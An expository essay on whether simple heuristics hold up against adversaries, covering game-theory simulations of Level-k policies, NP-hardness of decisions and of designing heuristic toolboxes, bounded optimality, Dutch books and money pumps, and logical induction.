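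Another simple rule divides money equally among all the available investments. Goldstein and Gigerenzer report that none of 14 more elaborate investment models consistently beat it. The rule uses no cues, so nobody can manipulate the result by faking one, but someone might still do so by changing the list of options. If four companies each offer one fund, each company gets 25 percent of the money. If one of them splits its fund into three nearly identical ones, it gets half the money because it now offers three of the six funds.

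### Catching a ball and catching a liar

The philosopher Kim Sterelny made a general version of this objection in his 2003 book *Thought in a Hostile World*. He argued that simple heuristics do well mostly on problems without competitors who respond to what the decision-maker does. "Catching a ball is one problem; catching a liar is another," he wrote. He asked for experiments on tasks such as judging whether someone is lying or will be a reliable partner.

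His contrast is a little too sharp. According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, bats, birds and dragonflies catch prey by keeping a constant visual angle to it, much as a fielder does with a ball. The rule is useful even though prey animals have every reason to avoid capture.

Some simple rules also do well against opponents who know the rule being used. In the early 1980s Robert Axelrod held tournaments in which strategies played the *prisoner's dilemma* repeatedly. In each round, each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. The winner was *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that even a perfectly rational player facing tit-for-tat has to play nearly the same way.

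With the usual payoffs, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points and mutual cheating gives each 1. A player who cheats a cooperator gets 5, and the cooperator gets nothing. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, an opponent who always cheats earns 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 points. The opponent's best plan is to cooperate nine times and cheat in the last round, which earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 and leaves tit-for-tat with 27. Full cooperation would give each player 30, so an opponent who can predict every move gains only 2 points and lowers tit-for-tat's score by only 3, because tit-for-tat punishes cheating in the next round.

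That protection disappears when the players meet only once. In *A Map of Ecologically Rational Heuristics for Uncertain Strategic Worlds*, Spiliopoulos and Hertwig (2020) took up Sterelny's challenge in this harder setting, using computer simulations of games in which two players choose at the same time.

### Ten policies in random games

One of their examples, with payoffs rounded to the nearest ten, shows how the policies work. Rosa chooses a row and Carl chooses a column. The first number in each cell is Rosa's payoff and the second is Carl's.

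| | Left | Center | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 60, 60 | 30, 90 | 90, 40 |
| **Middle** | 30, 50 | 20, 30 | 40, 20 |
| **Down** | 70, 70 | 40, 10 | 20, 50 |

A player who uses the *Level-1* heuristic picks the action with the highest average payoff, as if the opponent were choosing at random. For Rosa, Up averages 60, Down 43 and Middle 30, so Rosa picks Up. This takes little computation and ignores Carl's payoffs. If Carl expects Rosa to reason this way, Carl is a *Level-2* player and picks Center, which gives Carl 90 and Rosa 30.

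In the simulations, each player had between 2 and 20 actions. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig drew the payoffs at random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100. In competitive games, the two players' payoffs had a correlation of −0.5, so what was good for one tended to be bad for the other. The correlation was zero in neutral games and 0.5 in cooperative games. They also hid between 0 and 80 percent of the payoffs, which the players estimated from the ones they could see. Combining these settings gave 969 environments, each with 25,000 random games.

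Spiliopoulos and Hertwig matched each of ten policies against itself and the other nine, and scored it in three ways. The first score is its average payoff when every type of opponent is about equally likely. The second is its rank against the other policies, on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over all possible mixtures of opponents. The third is its lowest average payoff against any one of the ten policies. The last column of the table gives this third score for competitive games only, and the other columns cover all the games.

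| Policy | What it chooses | Average payoff | Rank over mixtures | Worst case | Worst case, competitive games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any action, at random | 1.3 | 6 | −5.4 | −15.3 |
| MaxMax | The action with the highest possible payoff | 17.3 | 41 | 3.8 | −8.6 |
| MaxMin | The action whose lowest payoff is highest | 17.5 | 45 | 11.5 | 3.8 |
| Level-1 | The action with the highest average payoff | 27.4 | 76 | 7.9 | −23.5 |
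| Dominance-1 | The same, after ruling out actions that would never make sense for the opponent | 27.7 | 81 | 8.2 | −21.6 |
| Level-2 | The best reply to Level-1 | 24.7 | 65 | −7.8 | −39.1 |
| Level-3 | The best reply to Level-2 | 23.6 | 61 | 6.6 | −2.1 |
| Social maximum | The action that could give the highest total for both players | 22.8 | 59 | 2.7 | −9.8 |
| Equality | The action that could give the most equal payoffs | 1.7 | 12 | −4.6 | −13.1 |
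| Nash equilibrium | Its part in a pair of actions that neither player would gain by changing alone | 21.2 | 54 | 2.2 | −8.7 |

On the first two measures, Level-1 and the closely related Dominance-1 beat all the others, including the far more complex Nash equilibrium. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig give two reasons. Level-1 never picks an action that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, at least when it has the true payoffs. It also makes no specific prediction about the opponent, so it can't be hurt by a wrong one. The second reason resembles the case for equal weights, which do well because they leave less to estimate.

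Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues (2022), in *Studies in Ecological Rationality*, present these results as directly opposed to Sterelny's view and conclude that some simple heuristics can do very well in highly competitive environments. They are right about average payoffs. Even in competitive games, Level-1 averaged 16.0, compared with 1.9 for the Nash equilibrium policy.

But Spiliopoulos and Hertwig limited the Nash policy to equilibria in which each player picks a single action, because equilibria that involve randomizing can take very long to compute. Many games have no single-action equilibrium, and in those the policy chose an action at random. This happened in 21 percent of competitive games with two actions per player and 93 percent of those with 20. Among games that had a single-action equilibrium, the Nash policy did about as well as Level-1 on average payoffs, but still worse in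 the worst case.

### Opponents built to beat one rule

Level-1's worst case in competitive games supports Sterelny. Level-1 scored −23.5 against Level-2, which earned 66.1 from the same games. Only Level-2 had a lower worst case. Even random choice, which gives the opponent no pattern to respond to, had a better one than Level-1.

How much a best reply hurts a player depends on how far the players' interests conflict. In neutral games, Level-1 earned 23.4 against Level-2, almost as much as the 24.1 it earned against a random player. In cooperative games, it earned 74.1 against Level-2, more than against any other opponent, because an opponent that can predict Level-1 can coordinate with it. Predictability hurts a player only when the opponent gains from that player's losses. The simulations did not include games of pure conflict, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, so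 they probably understate the harm a determined adversary could do.

Level-1's high average also depends on how often it meets Level-2, the opponent that beats it. Level-2 made up one ninth of the opponents in that average. Based on the scores for each pairing in competitive games, the cautious MaxMin rule would earn more than Level-1 if Level-2 players made up more than about 21 percent of opponents and the rest stayed in the same proportions. An adversary might well expect to meet Level-1 players, since Level-1 was the most common policy, or tied for most common, in six of the 11 analyses of human play that Spiliopoulos and Hertwig list. They suggest that as Level-1 players become common, Level-2 players may follow, though they did not simulate this.

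Thinking one step further ahead is not a lasting defense. Level-2 had the lowest worst case, −39.1, against Level-3. Level-3 seems much safer, with a worst case of −2.1, but the pool contained no Level-4 player to make the best reply to it. MaxMin's worst case of 3.8 has the same limitation, because none of the other nine policies was a best reply to MaxMin. The worst case in a fixed pool covers only the opponents the researchers included, so an adversary who studies one rule and designs a reply to it may do much more damage.

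The opponents in the simulations also couldn't influence which games they played or what the other player knew, because random draws decided the payoffs and which of them to hide. A real adversary may be able to offer only the games it expects to win, or to lie about the payoffs. Suppose Carl uses Level-1 in the game above. Carl's averages are 60 for Left, 43 for Center and 37 for Right, so he picks Left. Rosa replies with Down, and they earn 70 each.

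Now suppose Rosa can give Carl one false number. She tells him that Right pays him 130 if she plays Down, when it really pays 50. This raises Right's average to 63, just above Left's, so Carl picks Right. Rosa plays Up and earns 90, and Carl gets 40. Right is worse for Carl than Left whatever Rosa does, and Level-1 avoids such actions when it has the true payoffs.

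## Whether limited computation makes shortcuts unavoidable

Rosa and Carl's game has only nine outcomes, so either player could solve it completely in a few minutes. The second premise, that limited computation makes shortcuts unavoidable, depends on there being problems that no feasible computer can solve completely. Computer scientists have good evidence that such problems exist and include many everyday decisions. But a problem that is hard in general can still have easy cases, or a fast rule whose answers are always close to the best ones.

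### Polynomial time and NP-hardness

Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with their size. A method runs in *polynomial time* if it solves a problem of size n in at most about n^c steps, for some fixed number c. Comparing every pair of items in a list of n items takes about n² steps. Trying every subset of the list takes 2^n steps, which is *exponential* time. The table shows the difference on a computer that performs a billion steps per second.

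| Size of the problem | n³ steps | 2^n steps |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 microseconds | 1 millisecond |
| 60 | 0.2 milliseconds | 37 years |
| 100 | 1 millisecond | 40 trillion years |

Faster hardware barely helps when running time grows exponentially. If each added item doubles the running time, a computer a million times as fast can handle only about 20 more items in the same time, because 2^20 is about a million. Computer scientists therefore usually call a problem intractable if no polynomial-time method solves it.

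Many problems have solutions that are easy to check but seem hard to find. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking at 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 pairs, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second. But no known method finds such a group much faster than trying every set of 300 users.

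The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and the class NP contains those for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time method for solving it would provide one for every problem in NP. Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, though most computer scientists believe they do (Basu and Sabin, 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*). If they differ, no polynomial-time method solves every case of an NP-hard problem.

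Researchers prove that a problem is NP-hard by translating another NP-hard problem into it. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a parent who struggles to schedule appointments while a child colors maps with three crayons. If the parent could easily turn any scheduling problem into a map and read the schedule off the colored map, an easy way to color maps would make scheduling easy too. Since scheduling is NP-hard, coloring must be as well.

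### Choosing the best action

In classical decision theory, a rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by probability. With three actions and four outcomes, this is simple arithmetic. But a company deciding which of 60 items to buy has 2^60 possible orders to compare.

Rich and colleagues report that no polynomial-time procedure can find the best action in every situation, assuming that P and NP differ. Suppose an agent is paid $1 for naming 300 users of a social network who are all friends with one another, and nothing for any other answer. If such a group exists, the best action is to name it. A fast procedure that always found the best action, for networks and groups of any size, would therefore find these groups quickly, and so could be used to solve every problem in NP quickly.

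Settling for a nearly optimal action doesn't help the agent here, because every answer is worth either $1 or nothing. A method that guaranteed even 1 percent of the best possible payoff would have to find the group. Approximation is also hard in some problems with less extreme payoffs. In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed that it is NP-hard even to approximate probabilities in Bayesian networks, which represent how uncertain facts depend on one another. *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2019) points out that Gigerenzer and his coauthors cite this result against the view that people reason this way.

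Other hard problems have good approximations. Suppose a city wants a camera on at least one end of every street, using as few cameras as possible. Finding the minimum is NP-hard. But the city can pick any street that has no camera, put one at each end, and repeat until every street has a camera. The streets it picks never share a corner, so any solution needs a separate camera for each of them, and this method uses two. The method therefore never uses more than twice the minimum, even if an adversary chooses the street layout.

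Computer scientists have long suspected that no fast method can guarantee a result better than this by any fixed margin. *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) lists this among the conclusions that depend on unproved assumptions. The assumption here was the Unique Games Conjecture, and *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (Computational Complexity, 2026) discusses its proof in 2026. An agent that must place cameras quickly on every possible map therefore has to accept some error, but it can bound that error in advance.

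### The best program a machine can run

If limited agents cannot always choose the best action, it makes little sense to call them irrational for failing to. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian proposed a standard that a limited agent can meet, and rejected three others. A perfectly rational agent always takes the best action immediately, which is impossible when choosing takes time. A *calculatively rational* agent eventually finds what would have been the right choice when it started thinking, but a chess program of this kind might take 10^50 times too long. An agent with *metalevel rationality* chooses the best way to spend its thinking time, but making that choice also takes time and is often harder than the original decision.

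Russell and Subramanian's own standard is *bounded optimality*. An agent meets it if no other program would do better on the same machine in the same environment. In symbols, the best program is

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that machine M can run

where V(l, M, E) is how well program l does on machine M in environment E. They worked out such programs for a simple class of machines, with automated mail sorting as their illustration.

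In a hypothetical sorting machine, a quick reading of an address takes one second and is right 80 percent of the time, while a careful reading takes three seconds and is right 95 percent of the time. Half the letters reach the gate after two seconds and half after four, and the machine cannot tell in advance how long a letter will take. A letter that has no reading when it reaches the gate goes to the wrong place.

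| Program | Right after 2 seconds | Right after 4 seconds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick reading only | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Careful reading only | 0% | 95% | 47.5% |
| Quick reading, then careful | 80% | 95% | 87.5% |

The third program is the best of these for ordinary mail, though it still missorts one letter in eight. A sender could make it fail much more often by learning which handwriting confuses the quick reading and posting letters in bursts, so that the machine has no time for the careful one. Designers who expect such senders should include them in the environment E, and a different program may then be best. Even then, a bounded-optimal agent can be exploitable if every program its machine can run has some weakness.

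*Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2019) develops *resource rationality* as a way to explain human thinking. In this theory, the best decision method is the one with the highest expected utility after subtracting the cost of the computation it uses. Suppose a buyer who reads n reviews loses an average of $36/n through poor choices, and each review costs $1 to process. The total cost, 36/n + n dollars, is lowest at six reviews, with $6 lost to poor choices and $6 spent on reading. If each review costs only 25 cents to process, the buyer should read 12, and the loss from poor choices falls to $3. Cheaper computation reduces this loss but doesn't eliminate it, because at some point another review costs more than it saves.

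Under the same formula, if adversaries make careless buying four times as expensive, the buyer should respond by reading 12 reviews, even at $1 each. But someone has to know the formula, and Gigerenzer and his coauthors object that including the cost of computation makes the optimization problem harder, since there is more to optimize. Lieder and Griffiths answer that people rarely have to solve this problem, because evolution has already produced good decision methods for most of the choices they face.

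### Finding good shortcuts is hard too

This answer works only if evolution, or some other process, could have found those methods. Members of the ecological rationality program think that people have an *adaptive toolbox* of simple heuristics and a simple rule for choosing among them. *Demons of Ecological Rationality* (Otworowska, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2017) proves that finding a well-fitted toolbox is NP-hard. Rich and colleagues restated and extended the proof in 2019.

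In their model, a heuristic checks cues in order, as take-the-best does, and the first cue that applies determines the action. If none applies, the agent takes a default action. A selector of the same form decides which heuristic to use. The *ecological rationality* of a toolbox is the share of situations in which it picks a satisfactory action:

er = (situations with a satisfactory choice) / (all situations)

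The task is to find a toolbox of limited size that reaches some minimum score. The proof that this is hard translates Dominating Set, a known NP-hard problem, into a search for a toolbox. There are also a great many toolboxes to search, about 4 × 10^45 with ten possible actions and ten events that could serve as cues, and about 3 × 10^198 with 100 events. These counts alone don't prove that the search is hard, because a clever method can sometimes find the answer without checking every toolbox.

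Dominating Set asks whether k fire stations are enough for a group of towns, if every town must have a station or be next to a town that has one. We can turn this into a problem about buying chairs by creating one type of good chair and one quality mark for each town. Each good chair has its own town's mark and the marks of all neighboring towns, and there is also one bad chair with no marks. The task is to find a heuristic that buys every good chair and rejects the bad one while checking at most k marks.

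With six towns on a ring road, stations in towns 1 and 4 cover every town, so a buyer who checks marks 1 and 4 will recognize all the good chairs. If the buyer checked only marks 1 and 2, the chairs from towns 4 and 5 would look exactly like the bad one. The marks the buyer checks must therefore cover every town, just as the stations must. Anyone who could quickly find such a heuristic for any set of chairs could place fire stations just as quickly.

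This version shows only that a heuristic with a perfect score is hard to find. A buyer who takes every chair without looking gets six of the seven right. The theorem holds for any minimum score above zero, but it does not imply that a fair toolbox is hard to find in an environment where an excellent one exists. For example, adding seven situations in which no action is satisfactory makes a score of 50 percent as hard to reach as a perfect score was before, because the buyer then needs to get all of the original seven right.

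Rich and colleagues also tested several assumptions that might have made the search easier:

- It remains NP-hard when a toolbox that reaches the minimum is sure to exist.
- It remains NP-hard when there are only two actions, or only one heuristic.
- It remains NP-hard when the agent already has a good toolbox and only one event, situation or action changes.

The last and most surprising result is that no fast method can adjust the toolbox each time the environment changes slightly. If one existed, someone could start with a tiny environment, add one piece at a time, and adjust the toolbox after each addition. This would quickly build a toolbox for any environment, which the first theorem rules out. The reason is that a small change in the environment can require changes throughout the toolbox, so a process that makes only small improvements can get stuck.

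In their 2020 paper, Rich and colleagues applied the same kind of analysis to other theories of the mind. One of them, massive modularity, holds that the mind consists entirely of specialized modules, each using only a little of the available information.

| Type of agent | Making a decision | Designing the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Expected-utility maximizer | Intractable | Tractable |
| Adaptive toolbox | Tractable | Intractable |
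| Specialized modules | Tractable | Intractable |
| Resource-rational agent | Tractable | Intractable |

The first row differs because a short program completely describes the maximizer. The program lists every action, calculates each one's expected utility, and chooses the action with the highest. It is easy to write but takes far too long to run. The other agents decide quickly because the process that designed them already did the difficult computation. Rich and colleagues conclude that theories of this kind move the difficulty to the design process instead of removing it.

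Some preliminary simulations support this. In *How did Homo Heuristicus become ecologically rational?* (2015), Otworowska, Sweers and colleagues found that artificial evolution produced toolboxes good enough for survival but not ecologically rational. But the difficulty depends on the environment. Sweers (2015), in *Adapting the Adaptive Toolbox*, found restrictions on the environment under which a polynomial-time method can find a good toolbox. Without restrictions, even a single heuristic can be hard to tune. Sweers cites a 2006 result by Michael Schmitt and Laura Martignon that no polynomial-time method can always find the best order of cues for take-the-best, or even one close to it.

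### What this means for trained systems

Rich and colleagues intend their theorem to cover learning as well as natural selection. Training a neural network is a similar search, in which developers do heavy computation once to get a system that responds quickly. The theorems suggest that no feasible training method will find a well-fitted system in every environment where one exists, and that retraining may take a great deal of computation even when an adversary has changed only one cue.

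But the theorems are about toolboxes and modules, and results about neural networks show that this kind of hardness only loosely predicts what happens in practice. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network of three simple units can fit a given set of examples perfectly. Yet developers train networks with billions of adjustable numbers that often fit their training examples almost perfectly. A larger network has many more ways to fit the same examples, and developers use different examples from those in the proof.

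A trained system can also leave some of its computation until it has to make a decision. A chess program may combine a trained sense of which positions look promising with a search through possible moves. It can then use more computation on an unfamiliar position, which a fixed set of heuristics cannot do. Rich and colleagues guess that evolution similarly gave humans an ability to work out new strategies instead of a complete set of them.

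### Hard problems with easy cases

NP-hardness is about a problem's worst cases. The company that has to choose among 60 items within a budget faces the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. But if the budget is $10,000 and every price is a whole number of dollars, a computer can consider the items one at a time and record the most valuable selection found so far for each amount of money. This gives an exact answer in about 60 × 10,000 = 600,000 steps, instead of the 2^60 needed to check every combination. The method becomes too slow only when the budget has many more digits, because each extra digit multiplies the number of possible amounts by ten.

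Fortnow makes the same point about NP as a whole. Even if P and NP differ, existing programs may work well on the problems people care about. Rich and colleagues accept that their results may depend on unusual combinations of circumstances. They think this makes the analysis useful, since it gives researchers a reason to look for the conditions under which real minds can solve the problem.

Worst cases matter more when there is an adversary, because the adversary may be able to choose them. Sellers in an ordinary shop cannot put 30-digit prices on their chairs, so they cannot make the knapsack problem hard in this way. In other settings, an adversary can easily produce hard cases. Anyone with a computer can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers, but no published method lets an ordinary computer recover them from the product in a reasonable time. The person who sets this problem doesn't need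 to be better than the agent at solving it, because they already know the answer.

Still, an agent that cannot find the two primes can refuse a bet on one of their digits and lose nothing. An intractable problem forces an agent to rely on a fallible shortcut only if it has to act before it can find an answer, or if refusing to act would also leave it worse off. A player in a timed game and a company that needs chairs by Monday are both in that position.

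### Nim and Go

In some games, a player with very little computing power can play perfectly. In *Nim*, two players take turns removing objects from heaps. On each turn a player takes one or more objects from a single heap, and whoever takes the last object wins. To find the right move, write the size of each heap in binary and count the 1s in each column. For heaps of 3, 4 and 5:

| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
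|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The player should leave an even number of 1s in every column. Only the twos column is odd, and taking two objects from the heap of 3 fixes it. The heaps are then 1, 4 and 5, or 001, 100 and 101 in binary.

The opponent's next move changes exactly one heap, and so at least one digit in that heap, which makes that digit's column odd. The first player can always make all the columns even again by finding the leftmost odd column, choosing a heap with a 1 in that column, and switching that heap's digits in every odd column. This is a legal move because the leftmost changed digit goes from 1 to 0, which makes the heap smaller. For example, if the opponent takes the whole heap of 5, the first player reduces the heap of 4 to 1. The opponent must then take one of the last two objects, and the first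 player takes the other. The opponent can never take the last object against this rule, because that would leave every column even.

The rule still takes little computation in much larger games. With 100 heaps of up to 1,000 objects each, there are about 10^300 possible positions, but a player using the rule needs to examine only about 1,000 binary digits. If that player starts from a winning position, even an opponent with unlimited computing power cannot beat them. So an agent with limited computing power can sometimes avoid fallible shortcuts even when a task has far too many possibilities to search.

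Go appears to have no such rule. In 1983 J. M. Robson proved that under the Japanese rules, deciding which player can force a win takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the board. This result does not depend on whether P and NP differ. A player with limited computing power therefore cannot play perfectly from every position on boards of every size.

Robson's theorem is about how the work grows as boards get larger, but people play on a board of 19 by 19 lines. The theorem doesn't rule out a program that plays perfectly on that board and is small enough to run on an ordinary computer. A program can also be hard to exploit without playing perfectly, since an opponent gains only from mistakes that it can find and punish. To find out whether real Go programs make such mistakes, researchers have to play against them.

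### If the hardness assumptions are wrong

Apart from Robson's theorem, most of the hardness results above assume that P and NP differ. Fortnow is confident that they do but doesn't expect to live to see a proof. Basu and Sabin report that Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, wrote in November 2026 that a proof now seemed not far off. Researchers have recently proved a related statement about formulas built from addition and multiplication, but Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that this does not provide a way to settle whether P and NP differ.

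Several other hardness assumptions were disproved in 2026. The standard way to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero takes about n² steps, and the *3SUM hypothesis* held that no method could reduce the exponent below 2. A similar hypothesis held that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n places takes about n³ steps. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both with an algorithm that the AI model Claude discovered, which lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

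These results mattered a great deal to theorists but save very little computation. Ignoring constant factors, the new 3SUM method is faster than the old one by a factor of n^0.0008 on a list of n numbers. For a million numbers, that is about 1 percent. The new method would be twice as fast only on a list of more than 10^376 numbers. Alman and Vassilevska Williams also give a randomized version with an exponent of 1.998, which would be twice as fast as the old method on a list of about 10^150 numbers.

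Later in October, OpenAI released a proof that a stronger assumption, the exponential-time hypothesis, is false. The hypothesis was that every method for solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables, where c is some fixed positive number. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula made of three-part conditions. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new method's exponent is roughly n log log n / √(log n), which grows a little more slowly than n. The number of steps still grows faster than any polynomial.

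These refutations are a reason for some caution about P and NP, since Fortnow thought in 2016 that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove assumptions of this kind soon. But the evidence that P and NP differ is stronger than the evidence was for the refuted assumptions. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch explains that a fast method for an NP-complete problem would make every problem in NP easy, which seems very unlikely. He knew of only 15 to 20 problems equivalent in difficulty to 3SUM. Even if P equals NP, the polynomial-time method might be too slow for anyone to use. An agent is limited by how long a computation takes at the sizes it actually meets, and a proof either way might reveal little about that.

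### Shortcuts that more computation cannot replace

Even an agent with unlimited computing power needs assumptions when its data are limited. The *no-free-lunch theorem*, which David Wolpert proved for machine learning in 1996, makes this precise. Suppose a buyer judges chairs by three yes-or-no cues, which have eight possible combinations. The buyer knows from experience whether chairs with six of these combinations are good or bad, but has never seen the other two.

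Those two combinations could be good and good, good and bad, bad and good, or bad and bad. A buyer who predicts that both are good gets two, one, one and none right in these four cases, for an average of one out of two. Every other prediction has the same average. The six known combinations don't help, because all four cases fit them equally well. So if all the possibilities are equally likely, no way of learning from the data does better than a coin toss on combinations the buyer has never seen.

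To do better, the buyer must make an assumption, such as that chairs with similar cues are of similar quality. Such assumptions are often sound because the world is much more regular than a random list of good and bad chairs. But the buyer cannot tell from the data alone whether an assumption holds for combinations of cues missing from the data. If the buyer assumes that every chair with a long warranty is good, a seller can offer a bad chair with a long warranty and a combination of other cues that the buyer has never seen. More computing power would not help the buyer detect that the chair is bad, but testing it once might.

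The theorem gives equal weight to every possible world, including those in which past experience is useless, so it doesn't show that a sensible assumption will often fail in ours. A cautious buyer can also refuse any combination it hasn't seen before. It will miss some good chairs, but the seller will have to copy a combination the buyer already trusts.

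## Whether inconsistent choices can be turned into losses

A seller who offers a chair with an unfamiliar combination of cues profits from what the buyer doesn't know. Philosophers and economists make a more general argument, in which an agent loses money simply because its own choices are inconsistent. Limited agents are bound to be inconsistent somewhere, so premise 3 would hold for all of them if an opponent could always profit from inconsistency. But whether anyone can profit depends on who is trading with them, and experimenters have had little success in profiting from people's inconsistency for long.

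### Dutch books and money pumps

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets, each acceptable to an agent with inconsistent probabilities, that together lose the agent money whatever happens. Suppose a customer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that Linda is a bank teller and a 30 percent chance that she is a feminist bank teller, and will buy or sell $1 tickets on either claim at those prices. A bookmaker sells the customer a "feminist bank teller" ticket for 30 cents and buys a "bank teller" ticket from the customer for 20 cents. If Linda is a feminist bank teller, both tickets pay $1, the payouts cancel out, and the customer loses 10 cents. If she isn't a bank teller, neither ticket pays and the customer again loses 10 cents. If she is a bank teller but not a feminist, the customer also owes the bookmaker $1, for a total loss of $1.10.

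A *money pump* is a series of trades, each acceptable to an agent with inconsistent preferences, that leaves the agent poorer. For example, someone who has A, but prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, might pay $1 to swap A for C, another $1 to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. They then have A again and $3 less.

Few people have preferences as plainly circular as that, but many show a subtler inconsistency called a *preference reversal*. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two gambles:

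- a safe bet, with a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1
- a long shot, with an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50

The gambles are worth almost the same on average, $3.86 and $3.85. Many people preferred to play the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, 2016) works out what a trader could do with such a person. Suppose the person has $2, would choose the safe bet over the long shot, and names $3 as the lowest selling price for the safe bet and $5 for the long shot.

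| Trade | Cash afterwards | Ticket held |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $2 | None |
| Buys the long shot for $5 | −$3 | Long shot |
| Swaps it for the safe bet | −$3 | Safe bet |
| Sells the safe bet for $3 | $0 | None |

The trader has gained $2 without anyone playing either gamble, and can take another $2 if the person's preferences stay the same. But the trader needs the person to buy the long shot for $5, which was the price they named for selling it. People often ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it, and a person who would pay only $3 for the long shot loses nothing in this cycle.

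A limited agent can also protect itself with little computation. It can record what it has held and refuse any trade that would return it to an earlier position with less money. In the cycle of A, B and C, it would pay a total of $2 for the first two swaps and refuse the third, so the trader could not take more money by repeating the cycle.

Some choices that look inconsistent give a trader nothing to exploit. Arkes and colleagues borrow an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a polite dinner guest takes an apple when the basket holds two but declines when it holds one. Adding an apple reverses the guest's choice between an apple and nothing, which breaks a standard rule of consistency. But the guest is following the same principle in both cases, which is not to take the last piece.

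Consistency doesn't guarantee safety either. The buyer who overvalues every chair with a best-seller badge by $10 may have consistent preferences, so no one can run a money pump on them, but the seller still takes an extra $10 each time.

### Why a limited agent cannot be fully consistent

To obey the laws of probability, an agent must give every logical truth a probability of 1 and every contradiction a probability of 0. Someone who has not done the arithmetic might think there is a 30 percent chance that 8,051 is prime, and pay 30 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is. But 8,051 is 83 × 97, so the ticket was certain to lose, which makes this single bet a Dutch book. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) points out that the bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the bettor doesn't.

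To be safe from every bookmaker, an agent would therefore have to know all the logical consequences of its beliefs, an ability philosophers call *logical omniscience*. No computer program can do this, however fast the machine, because no program can determine for every statement of arithmetic whether it has a proof.

Fully checking even a modest set of beliefs for consistency takes too long, as Cherniak showed with 140 beliefs. Comparing beliefs two at a time would be quick but would miss some contradictions. For example, someone may believe that the key is in the desk or the car, that it isn't in the desk, and that it isn't in the car. Any two of these can be true together, but not all three. Testing whole sets of beliefs for consistency is NP-hard in general.

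For every limited agent, some possible bookmaker could take its money. How much this matters depends on what the bookmaker has to be able to do.

### Prices that no fast trader can exploit

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) proposed requiring only that no fast opponent can keep profiting from an agent. This standard is weaker than requiring that nobody can make a Dutch book against the agent, but a computer program can meet it.

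"Logical Induction" treats an agent's probabilities as prices. Each mathematical statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. If the agent gives a statement a probability of 0.7, it has to buy or sell that statement's shares at 70 cents that day. A theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved statements, and the agent tries to price statements accurately long before the prover reaches them.

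A *trader* is a program that computes how many shares to buy and sell each day from the prices up to that day. It is efficient if its running time on day n is at most polynomial in n. Suppose the agent always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share every day. If the proof arrives on day 10, the trader has never had more than $5 at risk. Each share it holds is then worth $1, and it gains another 50 cents every day after that. Its total gain reaches $500 by day 1,000 and keeps growing without limit.

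A trader may hold shares in statements that have not yet been proved or disproved, so the general definition uses the trader's possible net worths. Each day, these are its net worths under every assignment of true and false to the statements that is consistent with what the prover has proved so far. A trader *exploits* the agent if these values, over all days, never fall below some fixed level but rise without limit.

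Under this definition, a trader can profit without knowing which statements are true. Suppose it buys ten shares of one statement at 20 cents each and ten of another at 30 cents each, for a total of $5. If the prover then shows that at least one of the two statements is true, the shares are worth at least $10, even if nobody ever learns which one is true.

A *logical inductor* is an agent that no efficient trader exploits. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that such agents exist by describing a program that works in three steps:

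1. List all the efficient traders, and give each one a budget so that it can lose only a limited amount.
2. Combine them into one large trader, with less weight on those further down the list.
3. Each day, find prices at which the combined trader gains almost nothing, whichever statements turn out to be true.

If any trader on the list could make unlimited profits, the combined trader could too, because the other traders' total losses are limited. The third step prevents this by keeping the combined trader's daily gains so small that their total is finite.

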